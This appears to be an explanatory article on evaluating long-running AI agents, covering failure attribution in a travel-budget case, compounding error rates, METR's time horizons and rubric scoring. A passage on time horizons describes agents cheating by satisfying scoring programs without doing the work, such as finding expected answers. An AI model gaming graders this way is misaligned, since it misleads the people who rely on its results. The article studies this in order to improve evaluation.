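# Evaluating long-running AI agents: tracing an outcome to a step and collecting human feedback at scale

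## What a long agent run is and what its record contains

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it stops or something stops it. Evaluating a long-running agent means judging work that can take hours or days and hundreds of actions, often with no sign until the end of whether the job succeeded. The two main practical problems are tracing a result back to the action that produced it and collecting people's judgements of the work when nobody has time to read all of it.

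### The lodging-price case

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of failed agent runs with human annotations, describes one such job. A user wanted a three-day trip for one traveller from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. Several agents shared the work, including a lodging agent, a planner, a verifier and a manager.

At step 72 a search returned prices for several properties, not labeled as covering one night or the whole stay. TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, defines the price as a nightly rate, but the lodging agent took it for a two-night total. The agent copied five candidates into the team's shared notes with this error, starting with a flat at "$483 for 2 nights" at step 73 and another at $317 at step 74. At step 83 it recommended the $317 flat and calculated that $172 remained, which the planner divided between food and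 activities. The verifier approved the budget. When the transport plans changed, the verifier checked the lodging again and still treated the price as a two-night total. Near the end the manager corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activity allowance, changing it from $357 to $257, but left the lodging total at $317.

The final itinerary, at step 220, lists the flat for both nights but gives no price. At the nightly rate, the lodging costs $634. The flights cost $341 and $255, so the trip comes to $1,230 before meals. The human annotators held the lodging agent responsible and marked step 73 as the origin of the failure. The run continued for another 149 steps.

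The benchmark's own evaluator failed this run on commonsense checks and never ran the budget test. People found the overspend afterwards by reading the itinerary together with the pricing rule.

### Runs, logs and steps

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final state. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and manages its memory. In the travel case, the harness was a group-chat framework that passed turns among the agents. According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent always means testing the model and the harness together. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line agents, therefore treated seven models in three harnesses as 21 separate systems.

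The log is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool results. Papers also call it a trajectory, a trace or a transcript. In LongRCA Bench, entries are numbered from zero, and each contains the sender's name and role and the content, which may be a plan, a remark to another agent, a command, a web page or a test result. The average log there is about 182,000 characters long.

A complete log can still omit things that matter. It contains the text that passed between the agents and their tools, but not the files, databases and web pages themselves. For example, the search result that misled the agent did not include the pricing rule that exposes the lodging error. The sender's name can also be misleading. In one software-repair run, step 133 is logged under the terminal's name but contains another agent's report that it had finished its work. A required configuration file was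 missing, and the annotators held the reporting agent responsible.

A step is one entry in the log, and datasets differ on what counts as one. The lodging agent wrote its five candidate notes in a single output. LongRCA Bench numbers them as steps 73 to 77, but a log with one entry per output would count them as one step. Zhao and colleagues define a step as one turn of the agent, with one piece of reasoning and one action. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When dataset of failed multi-agent runs, counts one agent's action at each time step as a step.

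The choice also affects what a label means. The annotators chose step 73 because the faulty output starts there, but the flat that the team eventually booked first appears in step 74, and the log does not show that one note led to the other. For the same reason, mean run length does not indicate which dataset is harder. The mean is 156.3 steps in LongRCA Bench, 42.0 in the failed runs of Zhao and colleagues, and 22.2 in Who&When.

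Researchers who train agents can divide a run into even smaller units. Zhang's (2026) survey of training methods for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, divides a run into turns, turns into segments, and segments into tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. In one software-repair setup that the survey cites, an average run had about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

The outcome is the verdict on the finished run, often a single pass or fail. Anthropic's guide uses the word for the final state itself, before anyone has graded it. In both senses, the outcome is distinct from the agent's own account of what it did. A flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but a final-state grader, a program that inspects what the run left behind, checks the database for a reservation. Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks that Zhao and colleagues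 used, grades only the final state. A run passes if that state satisfies the tests, and intermediate actions earn no credit.

### The value of a state and the advantage of an action

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, has exact terms for how well a run is going partway through. Let s be the state at some point, meaning everything that bears on what happens next: the files, the shared notes, the messages so far. Let R be the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value of the state is the outcome to expect if the agent carries on from there in its usual way:

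V(s) = E[R | s]

With a pass-or-fail outcome this is simply the chance of success. Q(s,a) = E[R | s, a] is the same chance once the agent has taken a particular action a, after which it again behaves as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better, on average, than the agent's usual behaviour from that state.

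*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the more general form, in which rewards may arrive at any time. It replaces R with the sum of rewards from time t onwards, Z = Σ γ^(k−t) r_k, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a single reward at the end and γ = 1, the sum reduces to R. In both forms, the expectation assumes a fixed policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions.

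Invented figures for the lodging case show the arithmetic. Suppose that once the agent has the search results, it reads the prices correctly 70% of the time. The run succeeds 60% of the time after a correct note and 10% of the time after a wrong one.

- The value before the note is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.
- A correct note has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.45 = +0.15.
- A wrong note has an advantage of 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35.

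The two advantages always sum to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, because they are measured against the agent's own average.

If we add a verifier that catches and repairs half of the wrong notes, a run with a wrong note succeeds 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% of the time. The value before the note rises to 0.525, and the advantage of the wrong note shrinks to −0.175, so the same mistake does half the damage. An advantage depends on what the agents tend to do later as well as on the step itself. One log is not enough to determine it, because one run gives only one value of R.

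### Three questions about a finished run

Whether a run succeeded, which step decided the result, and what the developers should change are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues describe the usual development cycle as evaluating the system on a benchmark, searching by hand for the part that caused the failure, and then repairing it. In their view, finer benchmarks give developers more numbers to consult, but a person must still work out which component went wrong.

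In the lodging case, the evaluator determined whether the run succeeded, and the annotators identified the step where the mistake occurred. Developers still have to choose a fix. They could label the search tool's prices with their unit, add the pricing rule to the lodging agent's instructions, or have the verifier recompute every total from the original listing. Only changing the instructions alters the agent that made the mistake, but that may not be the most useful fix, because a verifier that recomputes totals would also catch other errors.

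Failure attribution is the search for the decisive step, and often for the responsible agent, in a run that has already failed. LongRCA Bench defines the decisive step as the earliest one that introduces an error that is relevant to the failure and still unrepaired when the run ends. The error in the food allowance does not qualify because the manager repaired it. The planner's allocation and the verifier's approvals do not qualify either, because they only carried the wrong price forward. Zhang, Yin and colleagues instead define the decisive step causally, as the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Nobody has shown that step 73 meets this definition, since the plan might have failed its commonsense checks even with the correct price.

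Credit assignment divides responsibility for an outcome among the steps that led to it, usually to train the agent. Pignatelli and colleagues define it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who asked how a machine that wins at chess could divide the credit among the vast number of decisions behind the win.

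Attribution takes one failed run and identifies where it went wrong, so that a person can fix the system. Credit assignment usually covers many runs, both successful and failed, and gives each action a number that makes the agent more or less likely to repeat it. A crude method gives every action in a run the same number. As Zhang's survey points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

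The two can point to different steps even when both work perfectly. In the invented example with the verifier, the chance of success is 0.35 after a wrong note and falls to 0.10 if the verifier lets the note through. The approval therefore has an advantage of −0.25, worse than the note's −0.175, and a training method that used advantages would penalize the verifier more heavily. Under the LongRCA Bench rules, the error would still be traced to the note, because a missed check never replaces the step that introduced the error.

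### What one verdict on 150 steps can tell an evaluator

A single pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. Picking out one step among 150 takes log₂ 150, or about 7.2 bits, so the verdict alone could not locate the decisive step even if every run had exactly one. It does show whether the final state passed the tests the grader ran. Averaging verdicts over repeated runs of the same task also gives an estimate of the agent's success rate on that task, which is the value of the starting state. This estimate is enough to compare two agents or to notice that an update has made one worse.

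One run gives a poor estimate of an agent's success rate, because an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts still fails one in four. Anthropic's guide therefore recommends several runs per task.

A failure may also be due more to the test than to the agent. The guide describes a Terminal-Bench task that called for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one particular place, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. In a simulated airline-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the evaluation counted this as a failure.

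A run can also pass despite serious errors. Zhao and colleagues examined 610 successful runs alongside 1,184 failed ones and searched the successful runs for serious errors from which the agent had recovered. Under outcome-only grading, such a run scores the same as one with no errors, and so does a run that broke a requirement the grader never tested. If the Fort Lauderdale itinerary had satisfied every commonsense check and the evaluator had still skipped the budget test, a trip at least $30 over its limit would have counted as a success.

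## Why scores on single responses do not predict a day of work

Hundreds of short tasks give an evaluator more data than one verdict on a long run, but an agent's average score on them does not reliably predict how it would manage a whole day. The designer of a short test prepares the starting point of every question, so a wrong answer to one does not affect the next. In a long run, the agent starts each step from files, notes and messages that it produced itself, so its mistakes can carry into later steps.

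### How small error rates compound

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that any error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If p is 99%, the agent completes a 100-step run 37% of the time and a 500-step run less than 1% of the time.

Now suppose the agent, or something checking it, catches and repairs a share c of the slips. The chance that a step does lasting damage falls to (1 − p)(1 − c), and the run succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ. The table uses p = 99%.

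| Steps | No slips caught | Nine slips in ten caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |

A test of single responses measures p but cannot measure c, because it has no later steps in which the agent could notice a mistake. Two agents that both score 99% could therefore differ about ninetyfold in their success rate over 500 steps.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repair helps in practice. Agents wrote a small web server and then received up to 100 change requests, one per round. Each request combined five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record. A program tested the server after every request, and the run ended at the first failure the agent did not repair. Without feedback from the tests, the best of seven open-weight models passed an average of 6.2 rounds in its best harness. Four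 of the seven averaged fewer than two in every harness. If the risk of failure were the same in every round, an average of 6.2 would correspond to about an 86% chance of passing each round.

The agents lasted up to 12 times as long when they could read the test results and retry up to twice. The stronger models also lasted up to six times as long in their best harness as in their worst. A score based on the model's single responses would not measure either effect.

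### Why the steps are not independent

The formula assumes every step has the same risk of error, regardless of the task or what happened before. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so errors are concentrated in the hard ones. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes 53% of its 100-step runs and 30% of its 500-step runs, far more than the formula predicts, because it completes most of its runs on the easier tasks.

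It can also be too optimistic, because early errors can make later ones more likely. Sobal and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which describes an experiment that gave models the plan and the necessary knowledge in advance, so that they only had to carry out the plan. Accuracy per step still fell as the runs grew longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* attributes this to self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its earlier ones.

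Checks can also fail together. The verifier in the lodging case shared the lodging agent's misreading, so checking the budget again added almost no protection. The 90% catch rate in the table assumes that each slip has an independent chance of being caught.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied task length in controlled experiments to isolate its effect. They define a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need to finish it, so an agent's wasted actions do not make the task longer. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight. They lengthened some tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks, and others by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated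 robots.

Performance fell sharply as tasks got longer, but at different points in different domains. A simulated robot can move one coloured cube reliably yet fail completely when a task needs three movements in sequence, while web agents can handle a similar number of steps. A constant error rate would not explain the robot's steep drop, because a robot that succeeds at 90% of movements would complete three independent ones 73% of the time.

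The kinds of failure also changed. In the longer tasks, planning errors and memory failures became dominant, such as losing track of a constraint the user stated at the start. A short test can miss this weakness because it gives an agent few chances to forget anything. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of length, because both ways of extending a task also add sub-goals, which make the task more complicated.

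### Projects whose parts depend on each other

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects collected from people with varied backgrounds. The agents worked in a simulated world with 70 web applications and 194 services that record what happens in them, and a project could take thousands of steps. Later parts of a project depended on earlier decisions, calculated values and files. Final-state graders and rubrics (written lists of criteria) together applied an average of 195 criteria to each project.

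The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness completed an entire project. This is unsurprising because, at 38.5% per subtask, a project of only five independent subtasks would succeed 0.8% of the time. Zero successes in 32 projects is still compatible with a true completion rate of up to about 9%, if each project counts as one independent attempt.

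Chua also gave the agents some of the benchmark's subtasks on their own, and found that the agents did substantially worse on the same subtasks inside the complete projects. The scoring criteria were identical, so the drop must come from doing the work inside a project. The agents may have built on their own earlier mistakes, or they may have handled a long history badly.

Agents can do nearly every part of a job well and still fail to deliver a working whole. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark that the software platform Replit uses to choose its models. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, and another agent then runs 544 test plans on the finished products in a browser. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

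Each product has 32 plans on average. If failures were independent, a 98% pass rate per plan would give a fully working product 52% of the time. The reported maximum is 65%, which would fit failures that cluster in the same builds. However, the 98% and 65% maxima may belong to different models, and the number of plans may vary between products.

Compounding also makes progress look sudden. Catasta reports that, over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%. If a build works only when 32 independent plans all succeed, a rise in each plan's success rate from about 90% to 98% would produce that jump. A chart of individual plans would show only a modest improvement.

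Work that begins in the middle of someone else's project is harder still. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) gave coding agents a project's history, its current files and a new request. Across 37 targets and six combinations of model and harness, the agents delivered everything required in 4.95% of cases on average. When Chen also gave them a correct statement of what the project should now do, so that they did not have to reconstruct it from the history, complete delivery rose only to 8.11%. The software still built in 96.40% of cases and passed the tests of existing behaviour in 90.99%, but it passed the tests of the requested change in only 9.01%. An evaluator who checked only the build and existing behaviour would have greatly overestimated the agents' readiness for the job.

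#### Errors carried from one submission to the next

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes in the work an agent submits affect its later work. It consists of 11 real projects, reconstructed with 13 professionals and divided into 150 subtasks. The projects include a refinancing, an audit and the processing of drug safety reports. Client feedback arrives during the work, as do 64% of the input files. The agent keeps its own files throughout, and nobody replaces them with correct versions. If its due diligence report is wrong, it has to draft the financing terms from that report.

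The researchers scored each submission when the agent handed it in and then scored the final package. On average, all seven systems scored lower on the final package, by 11.3 to 18.5 points out of 100. The final package scored lower in 69 of the 77 pairings of a system with a project. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final score, with 79.8 on its submissions and 65.0 on its final packages. In a financial due diligence project, its submissions averaged 88.4 and its final package scored 54.6.

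Carried errors explain only part of this gap, because the final score also includes requirements that no single submission could satisfy, such as agreement between all the files, and certain serious faults reduce it to zero. Individual cases show carried errors more clearly. In the due diligence project, a client corrected a payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 recorded the new figure in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculations.

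In an audit project, all seven systems met the criteria that dealt directly with the reviewers' comments, so they would all have received full marks on a test of those criteria alone. Only four carried the changes through to the other affected files, and only one met the requirement that a reader be able to trace the changes across files.

Agreement between files is no proof that the work is right, either. Several documents can repeat the same unsupported number.

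Agents sometimes repair their earlier mistakes. In a forensic accounting project, Claude Opus 5 failed to submit a workbook of reconciled transactions and scored zero on the second subtask. During the third, it found that the file was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, so that later work could refer to it. It finished with 84.1, the highest final score on that project, although multiplying the subtask scores together would have predicted a zero.

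### METR's time horizon

Another approach is to measure how success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises this fall with the 50% time horizon. This is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, at which a model succeeds half the time.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed a common scale because no existing test was both easy enough for a model from 2019 and hard enough for one from 2025. METR combined three sets of tasks and ordered the tasks by how long they took skilled people. They range from single actions that take a developer a few seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress for eight hours.

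METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When the task length t equals the horizon h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so METR can read the horizon off the fitted curve.

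The hours in a time horizon are the hours a person would need to do the task, and they don't directly measure how long the agent works. The horizon also applies to the kinds of task in the suite, which are mostly software, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can take over any job for one and a half working days.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody plans to check. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the measure ignores reliability and asks for results at 80%, 95% and 99%. Under the formula, with an invented but plausible slope of β = 0.6, a 12-hour horizon at 50% success becomes 2.4 hours at 80%, 24 minutes at 95% and under four minutes at 99%. The last two figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter but follow a similar trend.

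#### Why the longest estimates are uncertain

Fitting the curve requires both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails, and failures become scarce as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

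METR had already enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in the version it released in January (METR, 2026), 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. It remeasured 14 models, and most of the revised estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that even this suite was "now nearly saturated" and that stronger models would need longer tasks. METR later cautioned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new estimates, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

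How cheating is scored can matter even more than which tasks are chosen. An agent cheats when it satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answers. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes rather than failures raises the curve, and with so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can determine where it crosses 50%.

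Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in this range were hardly more difficult for the systems. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's more flexible model also predicted held-out results better, and he recommends reading any time horizon alongside plots showing how well human time tracks difficulty.

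#### The critics and the November update

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI could replace human workers. His two main complaints are about the tasks and the people who supplied the human times.

METR largely concedes the first point. Its original paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, programs score all of the results, there are no other agents to work with or compete against, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. The last difference bears directly on compounding, because if a suite's tasks rarely allow errors that an agent cannot undo, its results will overstate how well the agent does where such errors are common.

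Witkin also objects that METR measured human times on a very small and biased sample of its peers. If those people were slow by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but their growth rate would not change. Errors that vary with task length would distort the growth rate too, and long tasks are the hardest to time because each attempt takes so many hours.

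Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raises a separate doubt about whether the chart represents AI progress in general. Marcus cites a graph by Naam that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On that index, Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had set a record on METR's chart, is close to the existing trend. The comparison suggests that an unusually large jump on METR's tasks may be partly specific to software, although it does not show that the jump was an error.

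METR addressed some of this in its update of 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

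Results were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America connects the difference to training. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

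Usefulness to METR's own staff is a demanding standard, but an employer would apply a similar one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied how researchers test agents, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he was not surprised by the poor results on open-ended work. A day in an office includes a good deal of open-ended work, so a horizon fitted to automatically scored tasks is weak evidence of how much of that day an agent could handle.

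### Work that passes the tests but is not usable

Even within software, work that passes its tests is not always acceptable. METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review AI-written solutions that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software issues. The maintainers rejected about half of them, for reasons including poor code quality and disregard for the project's conventions.

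The difference is large enough to change how we should read a benchmark score. Sobal and colleagues put the most recent models at close to 80% on SWE-bench. If maintainers rejected half of those models' passing solutions too, they would accept only about 40% of all attempts. This estimate is rough because newer models may write cleaner code. A rejection at first review also need not be final, since a human contributor would normally receive comments and revise the work.

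Rejected code causes a further problem in a long run. A patch that works but ignores the project's conventions may do no harm in an isolated test. But in a project that continues for weeks, every later change has to build on that patch, and the code will become harder to alter even though the tests still pass.

Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in professional documents. Across their seven systems, the final packages averaged 75.8 for completeness but 54.4 for usability, the lowest of the five qualities they assessed. The agents usually produced most of what the client had asked for, but not always in a form the client could work from. In the forensic accounting project, Claude Opus 5's package scored 100 for agreement between files but 60 for acceptance of the package as a whole, because it did not make clear which authorisations were outstanding or in what order review and release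 should happen.

### What short tests are still good for

Short tests are cheap and give precise estimates for narrow questions. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for 500 independent tasks, compared with about 15 for 11 projects. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that a single run on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI and METR, cost $2,600. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, so the same money would cover at least 260 short tasks. Short tests suit a developer who wants to know by the afternoon whether an update has broken the agent's use of a search tool.

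MirrorCode also shows that agents can sustain long work under the right conditions. Each agent has to recreate a complete program without seeing its source code, and the copy must give exactly the same output as the original. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, which the researchers estimate would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. It solved 56% of the tasks overall, while the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. No model completed any of the largest programs, but even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The models may have seen some of the original programs in training, and few jobs have such an exactly defined result.

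Agents also tend to rank in the same order on short tasks as on long ones. Liu and colleagues found that their systems ranked in broadly the same order on individual submissions and on final packages. An index like Epoch's depends on benchmark scores generally rising together. A short test will often be enough to choose between two agents that differ clearly in ability.

It is less useful for predicting the size of the difference. With a pass threshold of 90 points, Claude Opus 5 passed 75 of the 150 subtasks in DeliverBench and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54. Their final packages scored 65.0 and 63.7, respectively. Claude Opus 5 took more than ten hours per project, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about two.

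## Scoring a run in parts: milestones, final-state checks and rubrics

Evaluators can learn more from a long run by scoring parts of its result separately. They can test several properties of the files and databases the agent left behind, give credit for intermediate results, or grade the finished product against a written list of criteria. Ten pass-or-fail checks give up to ten bits of information, but fewer if they tend to pass and fail together. TheAgentCompany (2024) and PaperBench (2025) made this kind of scoring familiar. TheAgentCompany scored checkpoints in a simulated software company, and PaperBench divided the replication of a research paper into a tree of weighted criteria.

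### Checking the final state

A final-state check compares the environment an agent leaves behind with conditions the task's designer wrote in advance, and marks each condition as pass or fail. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks on 20 long programming tasks. To check whether an agent started a service, for example, its tests look for an open network port and the right entries in the service's log file, so an agent that only wrote the start command would fail.

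Every job has two groups of tests. The first covers the new requirements, so its tests fail on the original code and should pass on the finished code. The second contains regression tests, which cover what already worked and should pass on both. The step score is the share of a group's tests that the agent passes. A "step" here means a part of the requirements, not an entry in the log.

Claude Opus 4.6, running in the Claude Code harness, had an average step score of 50.7% on the new requirements but met all of them in only 20.0% of runs. It averaged 99.1% on the regression tests but passed all of them in only 78.3% of runs. The runs that broke something must therefore have failed about 4% of their regression tests on average. Those failures lower the overall average by only 0.9 points, even though they might affect something essential to users, such as the login page.

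### Scoring milestones

A milestone is an intermediate result that the evaluator scores separately. The evaluator lists the results a successful run should produce along the way, usually writes a program to check each one, and gets the fraction achieved.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides 46 jobs into sub-tasks in this way. The jobs include reproducing experiments, repairing a robot's mapping software and playing long games. Some sub-tasks are marked pass or fail, and others earn a score between 0 and 1. For example, a reproduced measurement can get full marks if it is close enough to the original, and fewer as the error grows. In a game, the score can be the share of levels the agent completed.

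The researchers ran 17 models on all 46 jobs, for a total of 782 runs. With a pass mark of 0.95, 50 runs passed. Another 241 scored below 0.05, achieving almost nothing, and the remaining 491 fell in between. A single pass-or-fail verdict would have grouped those 491 runs with the 241. Ten of the models did not complete any job perfectly, but their average scores still differed. Ranking the models by average score gave a somewhat different order than pass rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so the model that finishes the most jobs may not be the one that does the most useful partial work.

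Partial scores also distinguish agents that give up from agents that wrongly treat the task as finished. In 14 runs, the agent stopped on its own with a score of at least 0.75 but did not pass. Kimi K2.7 Code stopped one database job with a score of 0.92. Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.11 when it stopped early.

Li, Li and colleagues ran all of their checks at the end, so a milestone that an agent reached and later undid earned no credit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) suggests repeated checkpoints to see whether progress continues, stalls or disappears. Milestones can also be unfair to an agent that solves the problem by an unexpected route and never produces the listed results. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing as milestones only results that any good solution must produce.

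### Grading the product against a rubric

The grader receives the product and the rubric, whose criteria often carry weights, and decides how far the product meets each criterion. The grader may be a person, a program or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's work. If c_i is the score on criterion i, between 0 and 1, and w_i is its weight, the overall score is

S = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

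Milestone scores usually use the same formula.

The people who write a rubric decide what matters and how much, and other people or programs can then apply those decisions to any number of runs, as in HandsOffBench. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for software they knew well, along with criteria for grading the results. The researchers asked them to think like a maintainer deciding whether to accept the change, then used the criteria to grade 3,495 runs by seven models. Programs check nearly all of the criteria, and judge models' decisions account for only 0.85% of the total weight.

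Most of the work comes at the beginning. Feng and colleagues spent an average of 40 hours creating each LongCLI-Bench task, which is why the benchmark has only 20 tasks.

### Weights, gates and dependencies

A weighted score can be high even when the product is useless. Suppose a rubric for the Fort Lauderdale trip has five criteria of equal weight:

- The flights are on the right dates.
- There is a bed for both nights.
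- The plan sets aside money for meals and activities.
- The activities fit within that allowance.
- The flights and lodging together cost no more than $1,200.

An itinerary like the one in the lodging case could meet the first four but fail the fifth, because its flights and flat cost $1,230. It would score 80% even though a traveller with $1,200 could not afford the trip.

Giving the budget more weight doesn't solve the problem. If the budget has weight w and the other four criteria each have weight 1, the itinerary scores 4/(4 + w), so w must be 36 to lower the score to 10%. An empty itinerary would then score 36/40, or 90%, because it costs nothing and so meets the budget.

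A gate is a criterion that must pass and usually carries no weight of its own. If the product fails a gate, the whole score is zero. Vrdoljak and colleagues use gates for conditions that no maintainer would trade for other qualities, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. They also use a milder rule, which they call a blocker. Failing a blocker limits the score to a cap k, for example 0.60:

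- If any gate fails, the score is 0.
- If every gate passes but a blocker fails, the score is min(S, k).
- Otherwise, the score is S.

Dependencies handle a different problem. In the example, the itinerary gets credit for setting aside money that the traveller does not have. *Interlock* (2026), a study of long-running agents, removes such credit by multiplying each criterion's result by the results of the criteria on which it depends:

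m̃_i = m_i × Π m̃_j, for every criterion j on which i depends

Here m_i is 1 if the product meets criterion i, considered separately from the other criteria, and 0 otherwise. If the allowance depends on the budget and the activities depend on the allowance, both lose their credit, and the score drops from 80% to 40%. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses similar dependencies when training models with rubrics.

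The choice of rule changes the scores a great deal:

| Rule | Over-budget itinerary | Empty itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal weights | 80% | 20% |
| Budget weight raised to 36 | 10% | 90% |
| Equal weights with dependencies | 40% | 20% |
| Budget as a blocker, cap 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Budget as a gate | 0% | 0% |

Only the gate gives both itineraries scores that reflect their value to the traveller. But it gives them the same score, even though a developer would much rather start from the first. Vrdoljak and colleagues kept partial credit for this reason. Four of their models earned full marks in only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with the best of the four clearly ahead.

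Other benchmarks use compromises. According to *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, the earlier benchmark Mind2Web 2 gives a score of zero if any critical criterion fails and otherwise averages the non-critical ones. *PPT-Eval* gives proportional credit for the critical criteria and limits how much the non-critical ones can lower the score. In DeliverBench, Liu and colleagues give some criteria negative weights, so the score falls when a product has a particular fault.

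Strictness can also change the apparent gap between two agents. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compares a strict, gated score with a relaxed version. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored about 61 under both. Claude Opus 4.6, which had at least one criterion at zero in 29 of its 70 attempts, scored 38.5 under the strict version and 50.2 under the relaxed one. Relaxing the rule therefore cut the gap from 23 points to 11. Readers who see only one score cannot tell how much the choice of rule affected the result, so it is better to report both.

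### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Writing a rubric takes so much expert time that evaluators are tempted to have a language model do it. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, March 2026) compared expert-written rubrics with model-written ones on work that has no single right answer. The benchmark has 33 tasks in which agents turn Figma designs into working web pages, and 183 chapters of teaching videos and presentations that agents produce from supplied sources.

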